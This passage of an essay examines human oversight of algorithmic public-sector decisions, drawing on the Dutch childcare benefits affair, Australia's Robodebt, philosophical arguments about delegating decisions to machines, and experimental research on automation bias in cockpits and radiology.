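- **Qualifications.** She should know enough to do this particular task.
- **Liability.** If she carries a great deal of it, her employer may be keeping her there mainly for that purpose.
- **Support.** Tiring or distressing work requires help, including psychological help.
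- **Adaptation.** The system should fit her work, and a process in which she must constantly fit the system is suspect.
- **Information.** She should have access to everything relevant.
- **Agency.** She should have the authority to change the outcome, and should regularly use it.

These are more useful than asking whether there is a human in the loop, because an auditor could check most of them without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. They come without thresholds, though, so an office could argue that 11 minutes is enough. The last one, the override rate, also means little unless someone knows how many recommendations were wrong. If a model's recommendations are right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer overrides only one in 100. A reviewer who overrides one claim in ten at random would look far more independent, but most of the recommendations they overrode would have been correct.

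### Moving the burden of proof

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that better conditions for reviewers would be enough. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven prescribe "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

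He first argues that people can't do what these policies expect. In experiments, they follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm often don't help. He reports at least one exception, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

The second argument is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can say an algorithm is better than people, then tell critics that a person checks it. Austria's employment service has advertised its algorithm's objectivity and precision while also calling it only a "second opinion". In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Ben Green points out that a risk score has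 no use if it must never change a sentence.

The Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial-recognition match. Their chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green agrees that the detectives could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the vendors put such a system into use. This argument holds even if the first one is too pessimistic. A reviewer who caught every false match would make it harder to object to a surveillance system that perhaps shouldn't exist.

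Green therefore wants the agency to justify using an algorithm before it starts. It would first have to show in writing that the use crosses no red line and that an algorithm suits this kind of decision. The more a decision calls for discretion about individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's role should be, and an untrustworthy algorithm should have little or no role. If people and software would work together, the agency would test the combination, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitor it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the published justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get council approval for surveillance technology in this way.

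In the caseworker's office, somebody senior would have signed a document stating, with evidence, that staff can spot the model's errors in 11 minutes. If the claim later proved false, investigators would know whom to ask.

The proposal requires evidence for the new system that nobody required for the old one, so staff who already make many mistakes could go on making them while the agency runs its tests. Green rightly answers that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige anyone to keep the status quo, but someone still has to propose and pay for the alternative.

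### What outsiders can trust

A claimant can't inspect any of this herself. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, Dowding and Taylor (2024) treat this as a principal–agent problem, a term from economics for cases where someone delegates a task to an agent who knows things she doesn't, as when a driver hires a mechanic. Checking everything the agent does would defeat the purpose of delegating. They distinguish dyadic trust, which rests on the relationship between two parties, from institution-based trust, which rests on the surrounding rules and organisations. For example, an airline passenger who knows nothing about the engines or the pilot trusts safety standards and the people who enforce them.

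Complex machine-learning models make this harder because even experts can't follow how they reach a result. Dowding and Taylor reply that people need evaluation more than explanation. An auditor can vary the inputs and see how the outputs change. Two economists did this with American employers, sending them identical CVs under different names, and found that the stereotypically white names got 50 per cent more invitations to interview. An auditor could similarly send a benefits model pairs of claims that differ only in nationality.

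Their argument deliberately covers only harms to people who have some say in whether to use an algorithm. They expect such users to pay for good information and to switch to better systems. A benefit claimant has no say and can't take her claim to another welfare state. Institution-based trust can still make sense for her, but only if auditors, tribunals and ombudsmen have the power to demand information and the independence to publish it.

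### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own contribution, and stopped their allowance without giving reasons. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that some parents had to repay everything they had ever received because of a tiny mistake.

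The authority added a risk model in 2013. It scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, learned from experience, and used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a factor, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). A civil servant then reviewed each flagged case. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why a score was high. They therefore couldn't tell whether a family had been flagged because of suspicious invoices or foreign passports.

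Better information would have helped families who had made no mistake, but it would have done much less for those who had made a small one, because the policy treated small mistakes as fraud. The model influenced which families officials investigated, while the policy determined what happened to those families afterwards. In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

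The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family from whom the tax office demanded €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took two daughters into care. Counts of children taken from affected families range from over 1,600 to 3,104, but neither figure shows how many were taken because of the debts. The number of victims is also disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims.

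A first parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. The report of a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), found that the legislature had removed the distinction between fraud and error, and that budget plans that counted on recovered money gave officials a reason to look for fraud where none existed. It warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

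The officials who reviewed flagged cases lacked knowledge and the power to change the policy, but nothing in these findings suggests that they lacked skill. Judges had both knowledge and power, yet the committee found that the administrative courts ignored results they knew were devastating. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had the courage to write in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

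The affair also shows a weakness in Ben Green's second stage. Members of parliament and journalists drove the tough fraud policy, according to the Dutch House of Representatives, so an elected body might well have approved the model.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme compared two sets of records and needed no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits by checking the earnings recipients reported every fortnight against yearly totals that the tax office held from employers. The department often divided a yearly total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

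Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), using that average makes it appear that the department overpaid her by A$450 each fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

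Staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves, sometimes by contacting employers. Under the automated scheme, the department wrote to the recipient and asked her to explain the mismatch, which might require payslips from years before. If she couldn't, the system could raise a debt based on the average, often without anyone looking at it. The department went from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to about 20,000 a week, the kind of change in scale that concerns Hovd. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people.

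Plenty of people raised doubts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, reconstructed what happened to them:

- Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't disclose the problem.
- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. It continued.
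- Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that year that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients never heard of them.
- An outside law firm gave a similar opinion in 2018. Officials left it in draft.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, as it was about to lose a test case in court.

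Some junior staff and lawyers clearly had the necessary skill and knowledge. Taylor and Carney also had courage, but they had no power over the scheme. The officials who did had good reason to keep quiet, because ministers wanted the savings. The Commission found that some senior officials had misled others or chosen not to speak. Training caseworkers in moral attention would have changed little. A published tribunal decision might have ended the scheme two years earlier, as might a rule like Green's requiring the department to publish its legal justification first.

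### Does this let individuals off?

One objection is that institutions don't feel guilt or go to prison, so when an inquiry blames the system, the people in it escape responsibility. The Dutch affair gives this some support. The whole cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, but an election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and formed the next government. If all three branches of the state are responsible, no individual has much to fear. Staff may therefore stop trying to catch errors that are officially someone else's fault.

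The best reply is that institutional responsibility, properly understood, shifts blame to individuals with more control. Wagner argues that liability should rise and fall with agency, so someone who gains real authority over a decision also accepts more liability for it. He cites the "just culture" in EU aviation rules, under which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but are not protected in cases of gross negligence or wilful violations. Such a rule would not protect an official who never opens the files.

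List and Pettit's three conditions give the same result for Robodebt. A senior official who knew of the legal advice and could have stopped the scheme faced a moral choice, had the evidence and had control. A compliance officer also faced a moral choice and had the evidence, but had very little control. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct. It couldn't penalise those who had already left, so the objection still has some force in practice. Naming a responsible person before a system goes live would help only if that person could still be held responsible after leaving the job.

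Junior staff still have some responsibility under this view, in proportion to what they can do. A caseworker who can't stop a false debt can usually record that it looks false and tell someone. How much anyone can fairly expect of her depends on what she risks by speaking up, which her employer largely determines. Staff have much less excuse for silence if their office protects those who report errors and acts on what they report.

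## Which decisions may be handed over: two opposed views

The Dutch risk model and Robodebt both worked badly, so neither shows whether it is wrong to delegate a decision to a machine that works well. Some philosophers think that in most cases there is nothing wrong with it. Others would keep certain decisions for people even if the machine never made a mistake.

### Relying on reasoning that nobody can follow

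Most people take the tablets their doctor prescribes without understanding the pharmacology. They could in principle train for years and check the prescription themselves, but hardly anyone does, and this doesn't make the prescription any worse. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), calls this a division of deliberative labour, in which some members of a group do the reasoning and others act on the result. Judges also sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning, perhaps because they doubt that they have the expertise.

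Ferreira thinks algorithms can have a place in such a division even when they are inscrutable, his word for what Wood and Rebera call opaque. He considers systems with so many interacting factors that no human could keep track of them. He sets aside systems whose owners hide how they work, because he regards such secrecy as a political problem.

Ferreira's argument depends on a distinction between knowing what an instruction requires and knowing its point. If a friend asks someone to close the door, she has to know which door and what counts as closed, but not that the point is to stop a draught. Ferreira calls her a knowing conformer if she understands the point and a mere conformer if she doesn't. The door ends up closed either way. A child who avoids the stove because her parents said so also escapes burns just as well as a child who understands heat.

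Mere conformity works when there are two ways to achieve the same end. In Ferreira's main example, a bank wants to lend to businesses that will repay. The manager could study each applicant's prospects, which would explain why a loan is worth making. Or he could follow an algorithm that compares applicants with past borrowers, using information such as customer reviews. If the algorithm sorts applicants correctly often enough, the bank and the businesses both get what they want, although nobody at the bank can explain a particular result. Ferreira concludes that people should judge an inscrutable process by its outcomes, since they have nothing else to judge it by.

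He admits that mere conformity is second best. A manager who notices that good reviews help an applicant can't tell how much they help, so he can't use that knowledge when the algorithm isn't available. Algorithms can also draw false conclusions. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because people more often place rulers beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous.

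Still, Ferreira argues that people lose by refusing guidance whose reasoning they can't follow, because they can then achieve only what they can work out for themselves. If they accept it, they achieve more when the process is good, and when it is bad they fail, as they would have anyway. That last claim is weak, because a benefits office rarely has to choose between an algorithm and nothing. The algorithm should be judged against the people it would replace. The Australians who were sent false debts under Robodebt, for example, would have been much better off if staff had gone on checking mismatched records.

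The argument also covers only part of ethical agency. A caseworker who follows a reliable score may get more payments right than she would alone, and so accomplish more, but she has no reasons of her own to give the claimant. Ferreira allows that mere conformity isn't enough where understanding is itself the purpose, as in education and, some philosophers argue, in legal judgement. Someone who wants to reserve decisions for humans could accept nearly everything else he says but argue that this exception covers many more decisions.

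### The evidence on accuracy

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before machine learning became common. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which people and formulas predicted the same things, such as who would break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 such studies in health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent.

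Meehl also described how a formula can miss a relevant fact. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg would predict that he will stay at home. The sale of the hostel claimant's phone is a fact of this kind. But in a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that experts who are free to override a formula tend to find too many such exceptions.

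One compromise is to have people and AI systems decide together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well they did together. To compare studies that used different scales, the paper expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The combinations beat people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), a category that would include a caseworker's choice between paying and refusing. For open-ended tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (0.19) but too uncertain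 to distinguish from zero.

Where people alone were better than the machine, people and machine together tended to do better still, but where the machine alone was better, the combination tended to do worse than the machine. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system classified hotel reviews as real or fake with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people with the system's advice. With photographs of birds, the system again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with advice.

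The results varied widely between experiments, and explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference on average. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about dividing deliberation between humans and AI, which might work better.

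In late 2023, for a well-known study titled *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses and the reasoning. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92 per cent. Its estimated advantage over physicians without the model was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

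Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and the finding that physicians gained nothing from it has not held up generally. In a 2025 trial by the same research group, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without, and roughly as well as GPT-4 alone. Also in 2025, Microsoft researchers tested a system on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which it had to ask for each piece of information and order each test in turn. Its best version diagnosed about 85 per cent correctly. The physicians in the comparison averaged 20 per cent, but the researchers had not let them consult colleagues or look anything up.

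In all of these studies, someone had already examined the patients and recorded the findings. Better evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram, marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, so at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. According to results published in 2025, radiologists who worked with the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. In 2026 the researchers reported that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it.

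The accuracy argument is therefore strong for diagnosis, where a biopsy or the later course of the illness usually shows who was right. It is much harder to apply to a claimant's excuse for reporting a job three weeks late, because no later test shows whether the office should have forgiven her.

### Letting a machine make the choice nobody wants

Some decisions have no right answer for a machine to find. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls a choice tragic if two obligations conflict and meeting one leaves the other unmet without cancelling it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some physicians had to choose which patients would get a ventilator. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. A man who believes he married on a Friday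 drops the belief when he learns that it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still want New York. Similarly, a physician who saves one patient may rightly go on feeling that she owed something to the other.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that there was no conflict, a form of denial that may not last. They can make the choice and live with the guilt and the blame. Or they can ask someone else to choose, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a field, but then that person carries the strain, as do the people who review violent and abusive posts for Facebook. Machines don't suffer in this way, at least for now, so delegating a tragic choice to one relieves people of the strain without passing it to another person. Danaher adds that people get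 this relief only if they accept a responsibility gap and stop looking for a human to hold responsible for the outcome.

He limits the claim to tragic choices, though he thinks many decisions about scarce public resources qualify. In his view, people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs. They should also make enough hard choices themselves to maintain their moral agency.

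One objection is that drawing lots would work just as well as a machine. Danaher approves of lotteries where the competing claims are equal, but he thinks a machine is more useful where there are many unequal considerations, as in dividing a budget between hospitals. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci also objects that managers who leave such a budget to a machine are as responsible for the result as if they had set it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even if the machine's choice leaves someone with a grievance, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

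Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap to accept. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes one. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that the debate partly repeats an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. If they are right, learning more about how the machines work won't end the debate.

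A more awkward objection for Danaher is that algorithms can make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to specify how much each value counts. He answers that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh values, and that this may sometimes be preferable for tragic choices. That is difficult to reconcile with his own conditions, because if nobody can see how a system weighs one patient against another, it is hard to be confident that it weighs them acceptably. An opaque system would also help a minister present a budget cut as a tragic necessity. Danaher does want people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. Robodebt would have failed that test, since nothing forced the department to average anyone's income.

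### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum was one of the first computer scientists to argue that people should keep some decisions whatever machines can do. In 1966, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he created the chatbot ELIZA, and he was worried that users believed it was intelligent. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of his 1976 book of that name, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which people can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In the earlier example of fraud reviews, someone made a choice in Weizenbaum's sense when they valued an honest claimant's wait at £60. The cut-off followed automatically from that value, so applying it is deciding.

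Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that they might even reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). He therefore thought the limits on using computers were ethical, not technical. He also thought computers had strengthened people's existing tendency to see themselves as mechanisms (Berry, *The Limits of Computation*), and someone who already thinks of judgement as calculation will see no loss in automating it.

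Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that people should not give computers tasks that require wisdom, because nobody then knew how to make computers wise. That argument is weaker today, since a language model can discuss a claimant's excuse at length and raise points that a tired caseworker would miss. Whether that amounts to wisdom is debatable, but it is no longer obvious that it doesn't. His other argument, that a machine's grounds for a decision are unacceptable even when the decision is right, doesn't depend on how good the machine is, but it does require an account of what is wrong with those grounds.

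### Someone to bear the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka bases her account on what decision-makers owe the people they judge. When a court sends someone to prison for life, that person deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will do to them. She calls this "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect everyone deserves simply for being a moral agent. To give it, somebody has to bear the moral weight, which means endorsing the judgement for this particular person in full awareness of its consequences. An official who reads out an AI system's conclusion doesn't do that, and this respect would be missing even if human experts agreed with every conclusion. Susienka's concern therefore applies even when there is no mistake, whereas most writing on responsibility gaps is about whom to blame for one.

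She confines the argument to high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. She also thinks that people lose something by handing over these decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to ask whether the law should be so harsh. Citizens who leave these decisions to machines may stop feeling that the laws are theirs to change.

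Susienka overstates one part of the argument by objecting that a statistical judgement is about people who resemble the defendant in certain respects, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Doctors rely on this sort of evidence whenever they choose a treatment, and a judge who thinks that a defendant will probably reoffend is also comparing him with other people. A better reason for wanting a human judge is that she can ask the defendant about his circumstances and take his answer seriously.

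The argument also sets a standard that many human decisions fail to meet. A caseworker who has 11 minutes for each file hardly bears the moral weight of a refusal, whether or not she uses software. Susienka doubts that adding a person to approve the machine's output would be enough, partly because reviewers would probably not override it often. So her view supports smaller caseloads at least as much as it supports restrictions on AI.

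She accepts that someone from a group that the courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to prevent that. She also accepts that AI may be the best option available in some cases, and she would let public debate decide where there should be a moral right to a human decision. These concessions make her view more plausible, but they also imply that having a human decide is one good among several, which greater accuracy could outweigh.

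Danaher and Susienka are largely concerned with the same burden. Danaher wants to relieve people of it where he can, while Susienka thinks the person whose life is at stake is entitled to have somebody feel it.

### Taking a machine's word about right and wrong

A related objection concerns the person who relies on the machine. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) imagined a woman called Eleanor who wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it and may not know what to think about leather shoes. The bank manager has the same difficulty with loans, but few people would think less of him for it. Many philosophers think moral questions are different, because acting well includes understanding the reasons for what one does.

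Another philosopher, Paulina Sliwa (2012), defends taking moral advice. Sensible people often do it, for example when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgement. A caseworker who knows that she gets harsher towards the end of the day might reasonably trust a second opinion on a claimant's excuse more than her own. Deferring occasionally for a good reason seems unobjectionable, but the worry is more convincing when someone defers by habit and no longer asks what the reasons are.

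*Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), an article in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, discusses Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman's version of this worry. Like Vallor, they fear that people who stop exercising judgement would lose part of a good life, even if AI made fairer decisions about hiring and lending than people do.

Yang thinks the danger is limited. Yang argues that a machine that could choose its own ethical standards might have the control over its actions that responsibility requires, but would lack the emotions through which people perceive what matters morally, as when someone recognises another person's suffering partly by being pained by it. Without those emotions, the machine couldn't be responsible, so people couldn't pass their moral judgement to it and would have an incentive to stay involved.

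If its premise about emotions is right, Yang's argument supports the claim that people ought not to defer completely. It doesn't follow that they won't, because people can have an excellent reason to keep thinking and still not do it. The operators in Elish's moral crumple zones got the blame whether or not they could have prevented the accident, which does little to encourage people to think harder.

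### A scan and a child

Suppose a hospital has 30 appointments for scans next week and 45 patients waiting. A model ranks the patients by how likely a delay is to harm them, and does this better than the consultants who used to do it. The case for delegation looks very good because everyone agrees on the aim, the hospital can find out later whose condition got worse, and a doctor who thinks her patient is too low on the list can telephone to challenge the ranking. Susienka would have little reason to object for most patients, since a short delay matters little to them. A patient whose cancer might spread in the meantime has a stronger claim to a doctor's attention. But her doctor could give her that by looking at her case and explaining the wait, without ranking the other 44 patients.

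Now suppose that social workers have to recommend whether a court should remove a child from her parents, and a model estimates the probability *p* that she will come to serious harm at home. Let *H* be the harm of leaving a child who then gets hurt, and *W* the harm of removing a child who would have been safe. If removal would prevent the harm, a simple rule is to remove the child when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*H* + *W*).

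The threshold is 10 per cent if *H* is nine times as bad as *W*, and 25 per cent if it is three times as bad. An estimate of 15 per cent can support either recommendation, depending on how bad someone thinks it is to break up a safe family. A better model would estimate *p* more accurately but wouldn't determine *H* or *W*. So Weizenbaum's distinction is useful even to someone who rejects his views about what computers can do.

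The estimate is also hard to check. Once a court removes a child, nobody finds out what would have happened at home, so the model's developers see home outcomes only for children who stayed, who probably came from safer families to begin with. Nobody is going to remove children at random to test a model, but economists can partly address the problem by comparing similar families that happened to have a strict or a lenient investigator.

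Danaher's argument applies surprisingly well to this case, because either recommendation may wrong somebody and making it is distressing. But he would delegate only to a system that people have good reason to trust, and such reasons are hard to find here. The parents will also want to know what they must change to get their child back. A social worker who merely conforms to the model's output can't tell them, so she can't do the part of her job that involves reuniting families when it is safe. This is a reason to keep the recommendation with someone who understands it, and it doesn't rely on any theory of dignity. Ferreira could accept it, because mere conformity would not achieve one of the purposes of the process.

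Susienka's reason would still hold if the model were always right and its output also showed the parents what to change. She would want them to hear the decision from a person who had faced what it would do to them and was prepared to stand by it.

### What evidence could not settle

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers can find out whether a model predicts harm better than staff do, at least where they can observe the outcome. They can study whether officials with smaller caseloads give people the recognition that Susienka describes. They can test Danaher's assumption that delegating tragic choices relieves the people who would otherwise make them. It might not, since a nurse telling a family that the computer gave the ventilator to someone else could feel worse than if she had taken part in the decision.

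But suppose researchers had answered all of these questions, and everyone agreed on what counts as an error. Suppose they had found that social workers make the wrong recommendation in 10 of every 100 cases, the model in 7, and social workers who see the model's estimate in 8. No further study could show whether having social workers decide is worth one more error per 100 cases with the model's help, or three more without it. Surveys could show what people prefer, but not whether they are right. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She takes it mainly as a reason to ask why people trust each other so little.

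Evidence also can't settle what a decision is for. Ferreira's method requires people to name a goal, such as loans that borrowers repay, and then compare ways of achieving it. If a hearing exists partly so that someone who understands a family's situation will judge it, then a machine without that understanding can't achieve the same goal, however accurate it is. Such understanding seems to be part of the purpose of decisions about removing a child, but not of scheduling most scans. Benefit claims are less clear. A claimant who reported something late by honest mistake may want someone to understand why, but she also needs the money and might reasonably prefer an accurate machine's decision today to a sympathetic caseworker's next month.

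## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

A person who checks a machine's decisions can protect people from its errors only if she notices them. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before benefits offices had risk scores, and found that people miss many errors. Later experiments with doctors, chatbot users and programmers mostly had similar results. The more encouraging results tend to come from settings where experienced staff do their usual work and have information about the case that the machine lacks.

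### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people run industrial plants, described the difficulty of monitoring a machine in a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operators with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is checking that the computer is doing its job properly, even though the designers installed it because it does that job better than a person.

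Bainbridge doubted that anyone could monitor an automated system well. Research on vigilance, which began with wartime radar operators, found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer decides faster than people can think, or weighs more factors than they can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A caseworker is in much the same position with a score that combines dozens of variables. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training because their operators get so little practice.

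*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how much such complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants the routine dealt with either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions throughout, while for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

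A gap opened after about 20 minutes. On average, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent. Even a fairly poor routine could therefore make people complacent if it was consistently poor. Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of routine, but few caseworkers have only one task.

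Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues found similar lapses in cockpits. In a 1998 simulator study, airline pilots saw an automated message that an engine was on fire, although no other instrument supported it. Almost all shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. In a simpler flight task, reported in 1999, all the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same problems. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, the students who had it followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time.

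The false memories make written reasons less reliable as a check. A caseworker who records her reasons after seeing a score may sincerely remember evidence that was never in the file.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that automation complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention away from the one that seems to need it least, which is usually the automated one. This seems more sensible the longer nothing goes wrong, though a visible failure reverses the shift for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey found the pattern in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone doesn't remove it. Some participants in the experiments they reviewed even looked at the readings that contradicted the machine but followed its advice anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. A record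 that a caseworker opened an attachment is therefore little evidence that she considered it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had earlier objected that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. If a gauge goes wrong once a month, a person who checks it at sensible intervals will still miss some failures, because checking it every ten seconds would mean neglecting everything else. Some of the missed errors in these experiments therefore occurred because people were attending to other work, and an employer who wants fewer of them has to give reviewers less of that work.

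### Wrong advice and missing warnings in medicine

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published what is probably the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

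| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment also compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had wrong ones, without any unaided readings, so the second group may have been somewhat harder to classify. The results are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead specialists at their own job, but they give little indication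 of how often this happens in hospitals.

Software can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the software missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. This is compatible with the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more cancers with software, because a program can lead its users to overlook a few cancers and still point out many more that they would have missed.

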